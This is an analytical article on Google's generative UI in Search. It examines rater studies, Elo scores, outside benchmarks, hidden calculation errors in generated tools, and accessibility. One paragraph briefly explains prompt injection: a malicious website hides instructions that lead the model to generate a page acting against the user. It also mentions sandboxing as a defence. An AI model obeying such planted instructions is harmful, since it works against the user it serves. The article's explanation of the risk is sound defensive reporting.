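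The product also differs from the prototype in when it builds a tool. Reid said that Search adds a custom tool or simulation when the model detects that one would help the user understand the topic. Most of the time, generative UI only produces a custom layout, as Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026. The prototype's rule is nearly the opposite, since it requires an application even for the time of day. Google's *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* advises people who already know what they want to describe the tool in AI Mode. Google hadn't explained at that point which kinds of queries would produce a generated interface without such a request.

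The published prototype's instructions forbid the model from using the browser's storage, so the pages it generates can't keep a user's entries for a later visit. A mini app such as a fitness tracker has to keep them, so mini apps must save their data in some other way or run under different rules.

Code that a model writes after reading the web also creates a security risk. A malicious website could contain hidden instructions for the model, an attack known as prompt injection, and the resulting page might then do something the user never asked for. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?*, a guide for businesses, puts security first among four things to address before a prototype becomes a product. It also describes MCP Apps, an approach that confines interface components to a sandboxed frame, a walled-off part of the page. The prototype's instructions forbid generated code from reaching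 outside its own page, but the model may fail to follow them, so they offer weaker protection than a barrier in the browser. Google's May announcement doesn't mention how Search handles this risk.

### Whether Search tests its code

In that announcement, Google said Antigravity and the coding skills of Gemini 3.5 Flash let Search build a response "completely on the fly". Google did not explain there, or in its recap or longer list of announcements, what Antigravity does between the question and the answer.

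When software developers use Antigravity, its agents check their own work and, according to Google, leave screenshots and browser recordings for the developers to review. Someone with a question about mortgages won't review a recording of a test, so any checking in Search would have to be automatic, and it would also have to be quick.

The prototype, as published, doesn't have this kind of cycle. The model writes the page, the post-processors repair it and the browser displays it. One post-processor adds code that reports errors, but that code runs in the user's browser, when the page is already there. The paper also mentions post-processors for "page analysis" without explaining what they analyse. It describes no stage at which the model tests its own sliders, finds a fault and rewrites the code.

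Bell hinted at checks in the product when she described "almost a visual QA process with the model" (QA is quality assurance). In December 2025, her team was still working out how to evaluate designs, and one possibility was a separate set of instructions for inspecting their appearance. This could help with a chart that covers its own labels, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong payment in a well-designed box. It is unclear whether Bell meant checking every answer before the user sees it or having the team assess samples to improve the system.

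It is therefore unknown whether Search runs, tests and repairs its code before showing it. To test the mortgage calculator, the system could open the page in a hidden browser, enter $300,000 at 6% over 30 years and check for a monthly payment of $1,799, then set the rate to zero and look for "NaN". But it would need the right answer from somewhere other than the code under test, and if it found a fault, the model would have to rewrite at least part of the page while the user waited.

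## Google's experiments with human raters

Google's main evidence that people prefer a working page to a written answer comes from its research prototype. Leviathan and colleagues showed human raters two answers to the same prompt side by side, and the raters picked the left one, the right one or "neutral". Researchers call the result a pairwise preference. Raters find this easier than giving every answer a mark out of ten, but their choices don't record how much better the winner was, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

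The raters strongly preferred the prototype's pages to Markdown answers. They preferred pages made by hired web developers to the prototype's, though by a smaller margin. The researchers had generated the prototype's pages in advance, so the raters didn't have to wait for them.

### Five answers to each prompt

The researchers used two sets of prompts. For the first, they drew 100 at random from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. For the second, they hand-picked 100 "information seeking" prompts, such as "Taylor Swift", "how to teach a puppy basic tricks" and "Which phone is the best?"

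Each prompt had five competing answers: a web page by a hired developer, a generative UI page from the prototype, a Markdown answer, a plain text answer, and the website that came first in Google's search results. Five formats make ten possible pairs. With two raters for each pair, there should be 184 judgements per pair on the LMArena prompts and 200 on the others. (Most of the published LMArena percentages fit 180 judgements better, so a few may be missing, which makes little difference.)

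The paper doesn't describe the raters or give the exact question they answered, so "preferred" could mean better looking, more useful or more trustworthy. According to *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated interfaces, most research in the field either measures the code or relies on a few raters and a small set of pages. Google's 192 prompts are a respectable number by that standard, but a single choice between left, right and neutral doesn't show whether raters trusted a page or liked how it looked.

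### What the raters preferred

The table gives the results for all ten pairs. In each cell, the first figure is the share of judgements that favoured the format named first, and the second is the share that favoured the other format. The remaining judgements were neutral.

| Pair | LMArena prompts | Information-seeking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hired developer v. generative UI | 50.0% – 35.3% | 55.5% – 30.0% |
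| Hired developer v. Markdown | 90.6% – 6.1% | 98.0% – 0.0% |
| Hired developer v. top search result | 91.1% – 6.7% | 79.0% – 4.0% |
| Hired developer v. plain text | 97.3% – 2.7% | 100.0% – 0.0% |
| Generative UI v. Markdown | 82.8% – 13.9% | 90.5% – 6.5% |
| Generative UI v. top search result | 90.0% – 6.7% | 73.5% – 19.0% |
| Generative UI v. plain text | 97.0% – 3.0% | 95.5% – 3.5% |
| Markdown v. top search result | 44.4% – 52.2% | 36.0% – 60.0% |
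| Markdown v. plain text | 81.1% – 1.1% | 84.0% – 13.5% |
| Top search result v. plain text | 58.9% – 38.3% | 70.5% – 24.0% |

The comparison with Markdown matters most for Google's case because chatbots normally answer in Markdown. Raters chose generative UI about six times as often as Markdown on the LMArena prompts and fourteen times as often on the information-seeking ones.

The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference between the two sets. About a quarter of the information-seeking prompts are explicit requests for something visual or interactive, including "maze generator and solver", "coloring app for 6 year olds" and "robot vs robot boxing game", which a Markdown answer could describe but not make playable.

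The comparison also changes several things at once, because a generative UI page has working controls and usually more pictures and a more elaborate layout than a Markdown answer. Raters clearly care about presentation, since they preferred Markdown to plain text by 81.1% to 1.1% on the LMArena prompts, and the two differ mainly in formatting such as headings and lists. A sixth format, a well-illustrated page with no controls, would have shown how much of the prototype's lead came from interactivity. Without it, the study is stronger evidence that people like rich pages than that they need programs.

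The figures for the top search result need similar care, because LMArena prompts are requests to a chatbot and some make poor search queries. In their sample brief, the researchers asked developers for a page responding to "Hi, what is a good recipe for a potato soup?" That prompt isn't in the information-seeking set, so it presumably came from LMArena. Google can easily handle that question, but a request to rewrite a paragraph or continue a story has no sensible top result. As Search Engine Journal pointed out, the prototype's lead over the top result was much smaller on the information-seeking prompts.

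Even there, the raters saw only one website, whereas someone using Google can try the second result or search again with different words. The 73.5% figure therefore reflects a lower standard than comparison with a whole page of search results. Raters still preferred the existing website to the generated page in 19% of judgements. They preferred it to the hired developers' pages in only 4%, which suggests that the prototype more often produced pages that were clearly worse than what the web already had.

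Raters preferred the top search result to the Markdown answer in both sets of prompts, which is awkward for any company that puts AI summaries above its links. The lead was small on the LMArena prompts but 60% to 36% on the information-seeking ones.

### The hired developers

To get pages for comparison, Leviathan and colleagues contacted 34 freelance developers through the hiring site Upwork, and 18 accepted. Each developer made between 5 and 20 pages. They spent about three to five hours on each page and were paid $100 to $130 for it, which works out to about $20 to $43 an hour.

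The paper calls these developers "human experts". They had good reviews and relevant experience, but they worked quickly, on a small budget, and couldn't ask what an ambiguous prompt meant. They could also use AI for research, text, pictures and code, and some said they had used AI tools. The study therefore compares an AI system with freelancers who may have had AI help, and it provides little evidence of what a professional design team could do in a month.

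The developers and the model received very similar instructions, which included putting interactivity first, avoiding "walls of text" and not using placeholders. This makes the comparison between the developers and the prototype fairer, because both were meant to produce the same kind of page. The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the owners of the existing websites had different aims, such as covering a subject fully or selling something.

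The researchers released the developers' pages as a public dataset called PAGEN, along with the prototype's results. Other groups can compare new systems with the same human work without hiring anyone. They can also inspect the pages on which the percentages are based, which is valuable because Google was evaluating its own technology.

The abstract describes the prototype's results as "at least comparable" to the developers' in 50% of cases. That figure combines the 35.3% of judgements the prototype won on the LMArena prompts with the 14.7% that were neutral. Counted the same way, the developers' pages were at least comparable to the prototype's in 64.7% of cases. On the information-seeking prompts, the prototype's wins and ties add up to 44.5%, which the abstract doesn't report.

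The numbers have also changed since the paper first came out. When Gemini 3 Pro launched, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen reported the study's score in *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro* as 56% to 43% in the developers' favour. The later version of the paper has far more neutral judgements and doesn't mention the change. The developers' lead is similar in both versions, at 13 points in the earlier one and 14.7 in the later one.

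Nielsen argues that the top search result is the more realistic human-made competitor, because nobody can hire a developer for every query. That is a good point about cost, but the developers' pages are still a useful measure of quality, and they show that the prototype had room to improve. Nielsen predicted that AI would overtake human designers by late 2026 on fairly simple problems, such as how to prepare a home for earthquakes. The paper has no scores for models later than Gemini 3, so it can't show whether that has happened.

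### Elo scores and the margin of error

The paper also converts the pairwise results into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. Players gain points when they win, and they gain more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The gap between two scores predicts how often the higher-rated side will win:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

| Format | LMArena prompts | Information-seeking prompts |
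|---|---|---|
| Hired developer | 1800.3 | 1821.5 |
| Generative UI | 1736.2 | 1727.3 |
| Markdown | 1437.7 | 1385.5 |
| Top search result | 1352.2 | 1424.3 |
| Plain text | 1173.7 | 1141.4 |

On the LMArena prompts, generative UI is 298.5 points ahead of Markdown. Dividing the gap by 400 gives about 0.746, and 10^−0.746 is about 0.179, so the formula predicts that generative UI will win 1/1.179 of the time, or about 85%. Generative UI actually won 82.8% of judgements, and 3.3% were neutral. Counting each tie as half a win, as Elo does, gives about 84.5%, which is very close to the prediction.

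The scores work less well for some other pairs because each one summarises a format's results against four different opponents, so the observed percentages are a better guide to any single pair. On the LMArena prompts, Markdown's score is 85.5 points higher than the top search result's, which predicts that Markdown would win about 62% of the time, but it lost that comparison. Its higher score comes mostly from its very one-sided victory over plain text. On the information-seeking prompts, the scores predict that generative UI will beat the top search result 85% of the time, but the observed share, with ties split, is about 77%.

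Elo scores are also relative to the other entries in the same table. Scores in each of the paper's tables average 1500, so a score of 1700 only means that an entry did well against the others in that table.

The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated. If all 184 judgements were independent, the 95% margin would be about 7 percentage points either way for a result near 50%, and about 5.5 points for the 82.8% result. But two judgements on the same prompt aren't independent. If the prototype makes a bad page about potato soup, both raters will probably reject it. If the two raters always agreed, the study would in effect have only 92 judgements, and the margins would grow to about 10 and 8 points. They could be wider still if a few people with unusual tastes did most of the rating.

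The lead over Markdown is far too large for any of this to matter. The developers' lead of 14.7 points on the LMArena prompts is less certain, because the margin of error is about 13 points if all the judgements are independent and 19 if the two raters always agreed. Their lead of 25.5 points on the information-seeking prompts is clear on either assumption, so the developers probably made better pages overall.

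### Whether the ability is "emergent"

Leviathan and colleagues also ran the prototype with five Gemini models, had raters compare the results, and described generative UI as an "emergent capability" of the newer models. Researchers generally use that term for an ability that weaker models lack and that appears fairly suddenly in stronger ones.

| Model | Elo, LMArena | Output errors, LMArena | Elo, information-seeking | Output errors, information-seeking |
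|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1706.7 | 0% | 1739.3 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1653.6 | 0% | 1578.5 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1623.9 | 0% | 1577.7 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1332.9 | 29% | 1361.8 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1183.0 | 60% | 1242.7 | 1% |

The LMArena results appear to show a sudden improvement. The two Gemini 2.0 models produced output errors on 60% and 29% of the prompts, while every model from Gemini 2.5 onwards produced none. Elo scores rose by 291 points between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only slowly after that.

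On the information-seeking prompts, though, even the weakest model produced errors only 1% of the time, so it could evidently write a page that worked in some basic sense. The paper doesn't explain why the models' error rates differ so much between the two sets of prompts. Perhaps the older models sometimes answered an LMArena prompt directly, as a chatbot would, instead of producing a page.

Quality improved a great deal. On the information-seeking prompts, where errors hardly matter, the scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash would beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 78% of the time, and that Gemini 3 would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro about 72% of the time. But these gains look more like a series of improvements than the sudden arrival of a new ability. This part of the study also compared the models only with each other. To show that generative UI was beyond the older models, the researchers would have needed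 to compare those models' pages with Markdown answers and find that raters preferred the Markdown.

"Emergent" is therefore too strong a word for these results, but the improvement matters in practice. A system that fails on 29% of prompts is unusable in a search engine, and by Gemini 2.5 the failure rate was no longer an obstacle.

The zeros presumably cover only failures that spoil the whole page, since the paper's section on limitations says that JavaScript, CSS and HTML errors still occur occasionally. The paper never defines an output error.

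Google has since replaced all of these models in Search. It made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode in November 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*) and added Gemini 4 Neon for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in early December (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*). If the trend in the table continued, the current models write better pages than any the raters saw, and the scores for Gemini 3 are probably a low estimate of what the technology can do.

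### How much the instructions matter

The researchers tested how much the prototype's long instructions contribute by comparing the full text with two shorter versions. The minimal version only tells the model how to search for images, generate images and produce valid HTML. The other keeps most of the full text but leaves out the "core philosophy" (which includes the rule about checking facts) and its examples.

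| Instructions | Elo, LMArena | Elo, information-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1553.2 | 1551.3 |
| Minimal | 1496.0 | 1488.3 |
| Full without the philosophy | 1450.8 | 1460.4 |

The full instructions scored highest in both sets, but their advantage over the minimal version was modest. Based on the scores, they would beat it about 58% of the time on the LMArena prompts and 59% on the others. Most of the prototype's quality evidently comes from the model itself.

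Oddly, the model in the last row, which had thousands of words of technical rules and no philosophy, did worse than one with hardly any instructions. A long list of rules about file formats and image addresses may distract the model when its instructions don't include the page's purpose. With minimal instructions, it may fall back on its defaults for a good web page.

The result could also be due to chance. The gaps imply that the minimal version would win only 54% to 57% of the time, which is within the margin of error for either set alone. Both sets produced the same order, which makes chance less likely but doesn't rule it out. The paper doesn't discuss the result.

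Neither shorter version has the rule about checking facts. The researchers reported only which pages the raters preferred, so it is unclear whether the pages made without the rule contained more mistakes.

### Accuracy and learning

The raters didn't have to check any facts, so an attractive mortgage calculator with the wrong formula could easily win a comparison. Leviathan and colleagues don't say how common the prototype's inaccuracies are.

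People's impressions of accuracy are also a poor substitute for checking. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied text answers on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. To save money, the site sometimes showed a stored answer almost instantly instead of generating a new one. The study compared votes on 265 stored texts that some visitors saw appear gradually and others saw all at once. The same texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors were also about 7 percentage points more likely to label a text incorrect when it appeared at once.

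If the speed at which text appears can affect whether people believe it, pictures and sliders may well affect this too. This is a guess, because the study of compar:IA covers only text. The study does show that a rater's approval can't replace a fact-check.

Raters' preferences also don't measure learning, which matters because Google promotes generated simulations as study aids. People may prefer an easy page but learn little from it. *Harnessing Generative UI for Education* (Kovshov, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), a later Google Research paper, warns that AI designed to spare users effort can lead students to let it think for them. The system it describes therefore generates simulations with hints, feedback on wrong answers, and five levels of increasing difficulty.

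This standard was much harder to meet. The researchers settled the idea for each simulation and the goals for its levels, then had Gemini write the page. Automated checks covered the page's appearance, solutions, readouts and mechanics. Only 3.5% of simulations passed all the checks at the first attempt. The system then used the criticisms to revise the code, and after ten rounds 69.3% passed.

This result contrasts sharply with the earlier paper's 0% output errors, though the two figures don't measure the same thing because these simulations were more ambitious than most of the prototype's pages. Still, a page can load and respond to clicks yet give the student an impossible goal. Ten rounds of repair are practical for a teacher preparing a lesson in advance, but much less so for someone waiting for a search result.

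Teachers liked the finished simulations. In a first study, 12 American teachers requested three simulations each. The researchers generated five versions of each one, and internal raters chose the best to send to the teacher. For 3 of the 36 requests, no version was good enough. The teachers rated the rest above 8.1 for usability on average, and none below 7.

In a second study, independent teachers assessed simulations on 40 topics, from the pH scale to volcanoes. They accepted 86%, a good result, though they saw only simulations that had already passed every automated check.

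The teachers' ratings also suggest which subjects suit a simulation. Physics and chemistry scored highest and biology lowest. Kovshov and colleagues explain that many biology topics require students to remember details, whereas physics has equations they can manipulate. A simulation of the stages of cell division, for example, tends to become textbook material with buttons added.

None of these ratings came from students. Kovshov and colleagues say the most notable gap is the lack of evaluation in real schools, and that they are starting a pilot. To find out whether a generated simulation teaches more than a written explanation, researchers would have to give students one or the other and test them afterwards, and preferably again some weeks later.

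### The missing wait

Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that their main result holds "when ignoring generation speed." Raters compared the prototype's pages with Markdown answers as if both were ready at once. Leaving out the wait is a large omission, because a Markdown answer usually starts to appear within seconds, while the prototype's pages often took a minute or two.

Markdown would tie with generative UI on the LMArena prompts only if the wait made about four in ten of the raters who chose generative UI switch to Markdown. That is a large share, but it is conceivable for a question such as the potato soup recipe, where someone could have read the Markdown version before the generated page was ready. People with a bigger task, such as planning two weeks in Japan, might not mind the delay.

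Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how people react to waiting. They studied delays on compar:IA that came from overloaded servers and were unrelated to the question. Slower answers didn't clearly lose votes, but visitors who had waited longer were less likely to ask a second question. Each doubling of the wait lowered that chance by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the drop came from the longest waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, visitors asked a second question 3.6 percentage points less often than in the fastest tenth, where it was about 10 seconds.

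A wait of 111 seconds is about what the prototype needed, and the loss is noticeable but not disastrous. But visitors to compar:IA had come to test chatbots and could read each answer as it appeared, so they may have been more patient than someone with a quick question for Google. The data also cover only completed answers, so they may miss some people who gave up.

Researchers can include the wait in an experiment by generating the pages while the raters watch. The survey in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) did this for 100 tasks. Three reviewers judged the delay for each task, and the task passed if at least two found the delay acceptable. The survey had only six reviewers in total, but Google could use the same method with many more people and let them leave early, as real users do.

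### How the prompts differ from real searches

Neither set of prompts is a sample of what people type into Google. Visitors to LMArena know they are talking to a chatbot and often want to test it. The information-seeking prompts look more like searches, and many are only two or three words long, but the researchers picked them by hand. Some reflect the researchers' own interests, such as "illustrated history of google", "speculative decoding for kids" (Leviathan's technique) and "Jeff Dean", a well-known Google scientist whom the paper thanks.

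The list contains no searches for a particular website, such as a bank's login page, and a generated page would be useless for those. It has few questions with one short answer, such as "is 897 prime?" (no, it is 3 × 299). The prototype is instructed to build an interactive application even for this question. A rater with time to spare might well enjoy a page for testing other numbers and prefer it to a single sentence, but someone who only wanted to know about 897 would be better off with the sentence.

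Many of the other prompts also have ready answers on the web, including those on Marie Curie, the history of tea and how to make pizza crust in an ordinary oven. The experiment therefore can't support Stein's argument about questions with no clear answer online. If anything, it suggests that people often prefer a generated page even when a good website exists.

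## Tests from outside Google

Google's researchers weren't the first to find that people tend to prefer a working page to a written answer. In August 2025, three months before Google's paper came out, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, reported a similar preference with a system they had built at Stanford University and Georgia Tech. (The study of compar:IA, whose first author is also called Chen, is a separate piece of work.)

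Outsiders can't easily run controlled experiments on Search itself, because they can't choose when it builds an interface. They mostly test models instead, including some of Google's, but the results don't necessarily apply to Search.

### The Stanford and Georgia Tech system

Chen and colleagues' system calls a language model several times for each query. The model first writes a specification that lists the user's goal and the features the page should have. It then turns the specification into a two-level plan. The upper level is a route through the page. For "I want to understand quantum physics principles", the route goes from a home view to tutorials, then a simulation, then a glossary.

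The lower level describes each component as a finite state machine, with a set of possible states, a set of events such as clicks, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and event. For example, a help window has two states, open and closed. If it is closed and the user clicks "Help", it opens. Because the model writes this down before coding, it has to specify what every button does.

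Next, the model writes the HTML, CSS and JavaScript. It has a library of ready-made parts, including a map, a calculator and a chart, and it can look up examples on the web. Finally, it revises its work using a marking scheme it draws up for each query. For the quantum physics query, one criterion was whether the interactive models demonstrated wave-particle duality. The model scores several candidate pages out of 100 and uses the best page and its marks to produce the next batch, stopping when a page scores at least 90 or after five rounds.

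Raters preferred the full system by 78% to 17% over a version with the plan but no revision. The lead shrank to 54% to 31% when the other version included revision but used the same general marking scheme for every query. Google's prototype, as published, has no comparable revision cycle, so it might gain a good deal from one, though the revisions can take several minutes.

The system ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which also wrote the 100 test queries. The queries covered ten subjects, including translation and data analysis. Half were short and half were detailed, and they included both general questions and requests for something interactive.

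The researchers recruited 428 raters, all American native English speakers with a degree who regularly used chatbots. Three raters judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. Raters compared the answers on seven qualities (fit with the query, efficiency, usability, ease of learning, clarity, looks and satisfaction), but not on accuracy, and then chose an overall winner.

| Comparison | Preferred generated page | Tie | Preferred text |
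|---|---|---|---|
| Test queries, against text from Claude 3.7 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Test queries, against text from OpenAI's GPT-4o | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| Participants' own queries, both answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% | 8.2% | 41.1% |

The abstract reports "up to a 72% improvement in human preference". That figure appears to be the lead of 72 percentage points in the first row (84 minus 12), which is the most favourable comparison. Claude, the opponent in that comparison, was at some disadvantage. It had added a generated document or program to 26% of its chat answers, and the researchers kept only the text, which may have left some answers incomplete. Against GPT-4o, the lead was 39 points.

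### Where text did better

The last row of the table is the most relevant to a search engine. Seventy-six people each supplied five queries like those they normally give a chatbot, then compared a generated page with a text answer for each. The lead for generated pages fell to less than 10 points.

Chen and colleagues call this "a clear advantage", which is too strong. If the 380 judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error on the lead would be about 9.6 points, almost as large as the lead. The actual margin of error is probably wider because each person made five of the judgements.

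However, the model changed as well as the queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fast, fairly cheap model, and Google's own raters later placed its pages well behind those of Gemini 3. The smaller lead could therefore reflect weaker pages as well as more ordinary queries. Running Claude 3.7 on the same 380 queries would have separated the effect of the model from that of the queries.

Participants also differed in their general preferences. About 30% preferred the generated page for at least four of their five queries, and 18% preferred text that often. The remaining half's preferences depended on the question. This supports Google's decision to build custom tools in Search only when they seem useful, rather than always make an application, as the prototype does. Chen and colleagues' system also always makes one, which they list as a limitation.

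On the test queries, generated pages did best in data analysis, where raters preferred them 93.8% of the time, and in business strategy and translation, at 87.5% each. Raters preferred them only 50% of the time in advanced AI topics, many of which were mathematical. Each subject had only ten queries, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much, but it makes sense that people want to manipulate a table of sales figures but just read an explanation of a proof.

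The lead also depended on what the raters were judging. They preferred the generated pages to GPT-4o's answers by 80% to 13% on looks, but by only 54% to 41% on how efficiently a user could complete the task. Some raters found text better for easy questions. One preferred the written answer on designing a high-school mathematics curriculum because it set out the steps clearly, and another described a generated page as "a somewhat complex and unfamiliar app".

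An independent study therefore supports Google's finding that people prefer generated pages to Markdown, at least for prompts chosen by researchers or models. The evidence is much weaker for people's own questions.

### Whether the pages do what they should

*MiniAppBench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour instead of preference. It uses "MiniApp" to mean any interactive page that a model writes in reply to a request. The term is therefore closer to generative UI and is unrelated to Google's mini apps.

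The benchmark has 500 tasks based on requests from a platform where users had generated more than 10 million such pages. Only 77 are the users' own requests. A language model wrote the rest as variations, often harder. For example, it turned "Simulate the solar system" into a request for a planet on an elliptical orbit, with shading to show equal areas swept out in equal times.

Each model writes a single HTML file. An AI agent then opens the page in a browser, clicks and types as a person would, and reads the code. It gives scores from 0 to 1 for how well the page serves the user's purpose, how well it is built, and how it behaves. The page passes only if all three scores are at least 0.8. In one example, a demonstration of gravity with a falling apple got 0.9 for both purpose and construction. But it got 0.3 for behaviour and failed, because the apple's motion broke the laws of physics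 and the apple disappeared after repeated clicks.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of them passed.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.8% | 43.1% | 18.6% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.1% | 41.2% | 22.3% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 62.0% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.8% | 16.9% | 4.1% | 17.6% |
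| Average of all 16 models | 34.1% | 13.9% | 4.3% | 17.1% |

The agent's verdicts seem reliable. Four human experts assessed 600 of the pages and agreed with the agent 91% to 95% of the time. The difficulty levels are less informative. The researchers based them on how often a set of baseline models passed each task, so low scores on the "hard" tasks partly reflect how those tasks were labelled.

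The result for Gemini 3 Pro matters most here because Google's prototype ran on that model. Leviathan and colleagues reported no output errors for Gemini 3, yet it failed almost three-quarters of the tasks in this test. The results differ mostly because the two studies counted different things as failures. A page can load without an error and still simulate a week that ends after five days, which is one of the failures Zhang and colleagues describe. Their test also left out the prototype's long instructions, web search and automatic repairs, so the prototype might have done better.

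Gemini 3 Pro passed more than half of the tasks in visualisation and lifestyle, but only 19% in science and 14% in tools, which includes schedulers and calculators. These low scores matter because Google's own examples rely heavily on science simulations and practical tools.

These models are now about a year old, and newer ones are certainly better. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites in November 2026, using newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Eighty of the sites got a perfect score for doing what the instructions required. The task was easier in some ways, since the agents had detailed instructions and ready-made data, and were building fairly conventional sites: a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. Still, 27.5% is probably far too low for the models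 now in Search, so the kinds of failure in *MiniAppBench* are a more useful guide than its percentages.

One of those kinds is the control that does nothing. *I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turn ideas from 201 scientific papers into interactive pages. A program operated the buttons and sliders and recorded whether the page changed. Depending on the subject, 78% to 97% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's pages built successfully, but its rate of successful interaction was only 28% to 48%. GPT-5.4's interaction rate was higher, at 48% to 66%. One page by Kimi K2.5 looked polished, but its slider, scatter plot and switches did not respond.

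The interaction rates call for some caution. The formula in the paper counts pages on which at least one control works, but a chart counts the share of individual controls that work. The program also looked only for changes in the page's underlying structure. JavaScript can redraw a picture without changing that structure, so the test may have missed some working simulations. The test would also count a slider as a success if it changed a number to the wrong value.

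### How an interface can hide a mistake

Users will notice a broken slider more easily than a wrong formula behind a working one. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the second kind of error in engineering. The researchers had three language models write input files for MOOSE, a program that simulates physical processes such as heat flow, and compared the equations in each file with those in an expert's version. Of the files that ran, 41% to 60% described a different physical problem from the one requested.

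MOOSE files are specialised and far harder to write than a mortgage calculator, so generated calculators are unlikely to have errors half the time. But the finding that running without an error is weak evidence of correctness still applies to them.

Suppose the user from the earlier mortgage example asks for a calculator and sets it to $300,000 at 6% over 30 years. The correct monthly rate is still 0.5%, because American lenders quote a nominal annual rate, which is twelve times the monthly rate.

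Now suppose the model treats the 6% as an effective annual rate, which already includes the effect of compounding. It would then look for the monthly rate that grows to exactly 6% over a year:

1.06^(1/12) − 1 ≈ 0.00487, or 0.487% a month

That conversion is correct for the annual yield on a savings account, so it probably appears many times in a model's training data. Even if the rest of the code is perfect and uses the standard payment formula, the faulty page shows about $1,768 a month instead of $1,799. It looks and responds exactly like the correct page. A borrower who relied on it would budget $31 too little every month, or about $11,000 over the life of the loan.

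A written answer could contain the same mistake, and it would be just as hard to detect if the answer gave only the final figure. But if the answer showed its working, readers would see "0.487% a month", which appears only in the code of the calculator, and anyone who divided 6 by 12 would notice that something was wrong.

The figures on the faulty page also agree with each other, because the payment, the total interest and the chart of the remaining debt all use the same wrong rate. The debt reaches zero after exactly 360 payments, as it should. People usually take this kind of agreement as a sign that a calculation is right, so they could miss the error.

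A calculator also gives far more answers than a sentence, because each position of the sliders produces a new result. Nobody will check more than a few. A loan calculator could be correct for every ordinary loan and fail only at an interest rate of zero or a term of 40 years.

Good presentation probably makes users less suspicious. In Chen and colleagues' study, 86.5% of raters' comments on credibility and professionalism favoured the generated page, even though many people said both answers were reasonable. The researchers warn that a polished, tool-like page may make people overconfident in content that could be wrong.

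*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) offers related evidence from an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in its summaries without further checks at 4 or 5, although the system had required them to stop at checkpoints. This shows that a sizeable minority will trust a pleasant tool very quickly. It doesn't show that interfaces are worse, because the average rating was neutral and the summaries were text.

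### How to check a generated calculator

Controls have one advantage over a sentence because users can experiment with them. *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (2026) describes an instructor who used AI to write interactive pages for engineering courses. The instructor read the code, compared the mathematics with a textbook, and ran the pages' built-in checks at default, extreme and random settings. Someone with a question about a mortgage won't do all of that, but a shorter check takes a few minutes.

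| Check | Correct page | Faulty page |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the first month at 6% | $1,500 | $1,460 |
| Monthly payment at 0% | $833 | $833 |
| Monthly payment at 60% | $15,000 | $11,983 |
| Monthly payment at 6%, compared with a second calculator | $1,799 | $1,768 |

The first row uses a case with a known answer. A year's interest on $300,000 at 6% is $18,000, so the first month's interest must be $1,500. If the page has a payment schedule, its first line shows the mistake.

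Extreme inputs are useful when the right answer is obvious. A rate of 0% can expose the "NaN" error described earlier, but not the wrong conversion, because both methods give a monthly rate of zero. At 60%, nearly all of a 30-year loan's monthly payment is interest, so the payment should be almost exactly 5% of the loan, or $15,000. The faulty page's answer is off by $3,000. Some calculators won't accept a rate that high, but any increase in the rate makes the error larger.

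The easiest check is a second calculator from another source, such as a bank. Some calculators add property tax and insurance automatically, and the user should leave these out. Asking the same AI to make another calculator is less reliable because it may repeat the mistake.

Similar checks work for simulations. In a model of a watch, a 60-tooth wheel should turn a 10-tooth wheel six times for each turn it makes. If a simulation of a thrown ball has a gravity slider, setting it to zero should make the ball travel in a straight line. These checks catch only some errors, and they require a little knowledge of the subject, which people who ask for an explanation often lack.

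### Accessibility

A page can also work for some users and be unusable for others. Blind people often use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, but it can't tell them what a button does if the code gives the button no name. People with poor eyesight need enough contrast between text and background. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, include requirements for both.

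Huq and colleagues tested 90 websites, and none met all the requirements they checked. A program opened pages and filled in forms on each site as a user would, while three automatic checkers looked for faults. They found an average of 80 faulty elements per site. Every site had text with too little contrast, and some also had unlabelled form fields or controls that didn't work from a keyboard. Tests with a small group of blind users confirmed that the faults caused real difficulties.

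In nearly half of the runs with readable reasoning, the model mentioned accessibility at least once, yet no agent ran an accessibility check unless the researchers gave it special instructions. One of these, a general guide to accessibility, raised the average accessibility score from 88 to 92 out of 100, but the score for doing what the user had asked fell by 19 points. Kovshov and colleagues had a similar problem at Google when they repaired their educational simulations, where results on some checks got worse as others improved.

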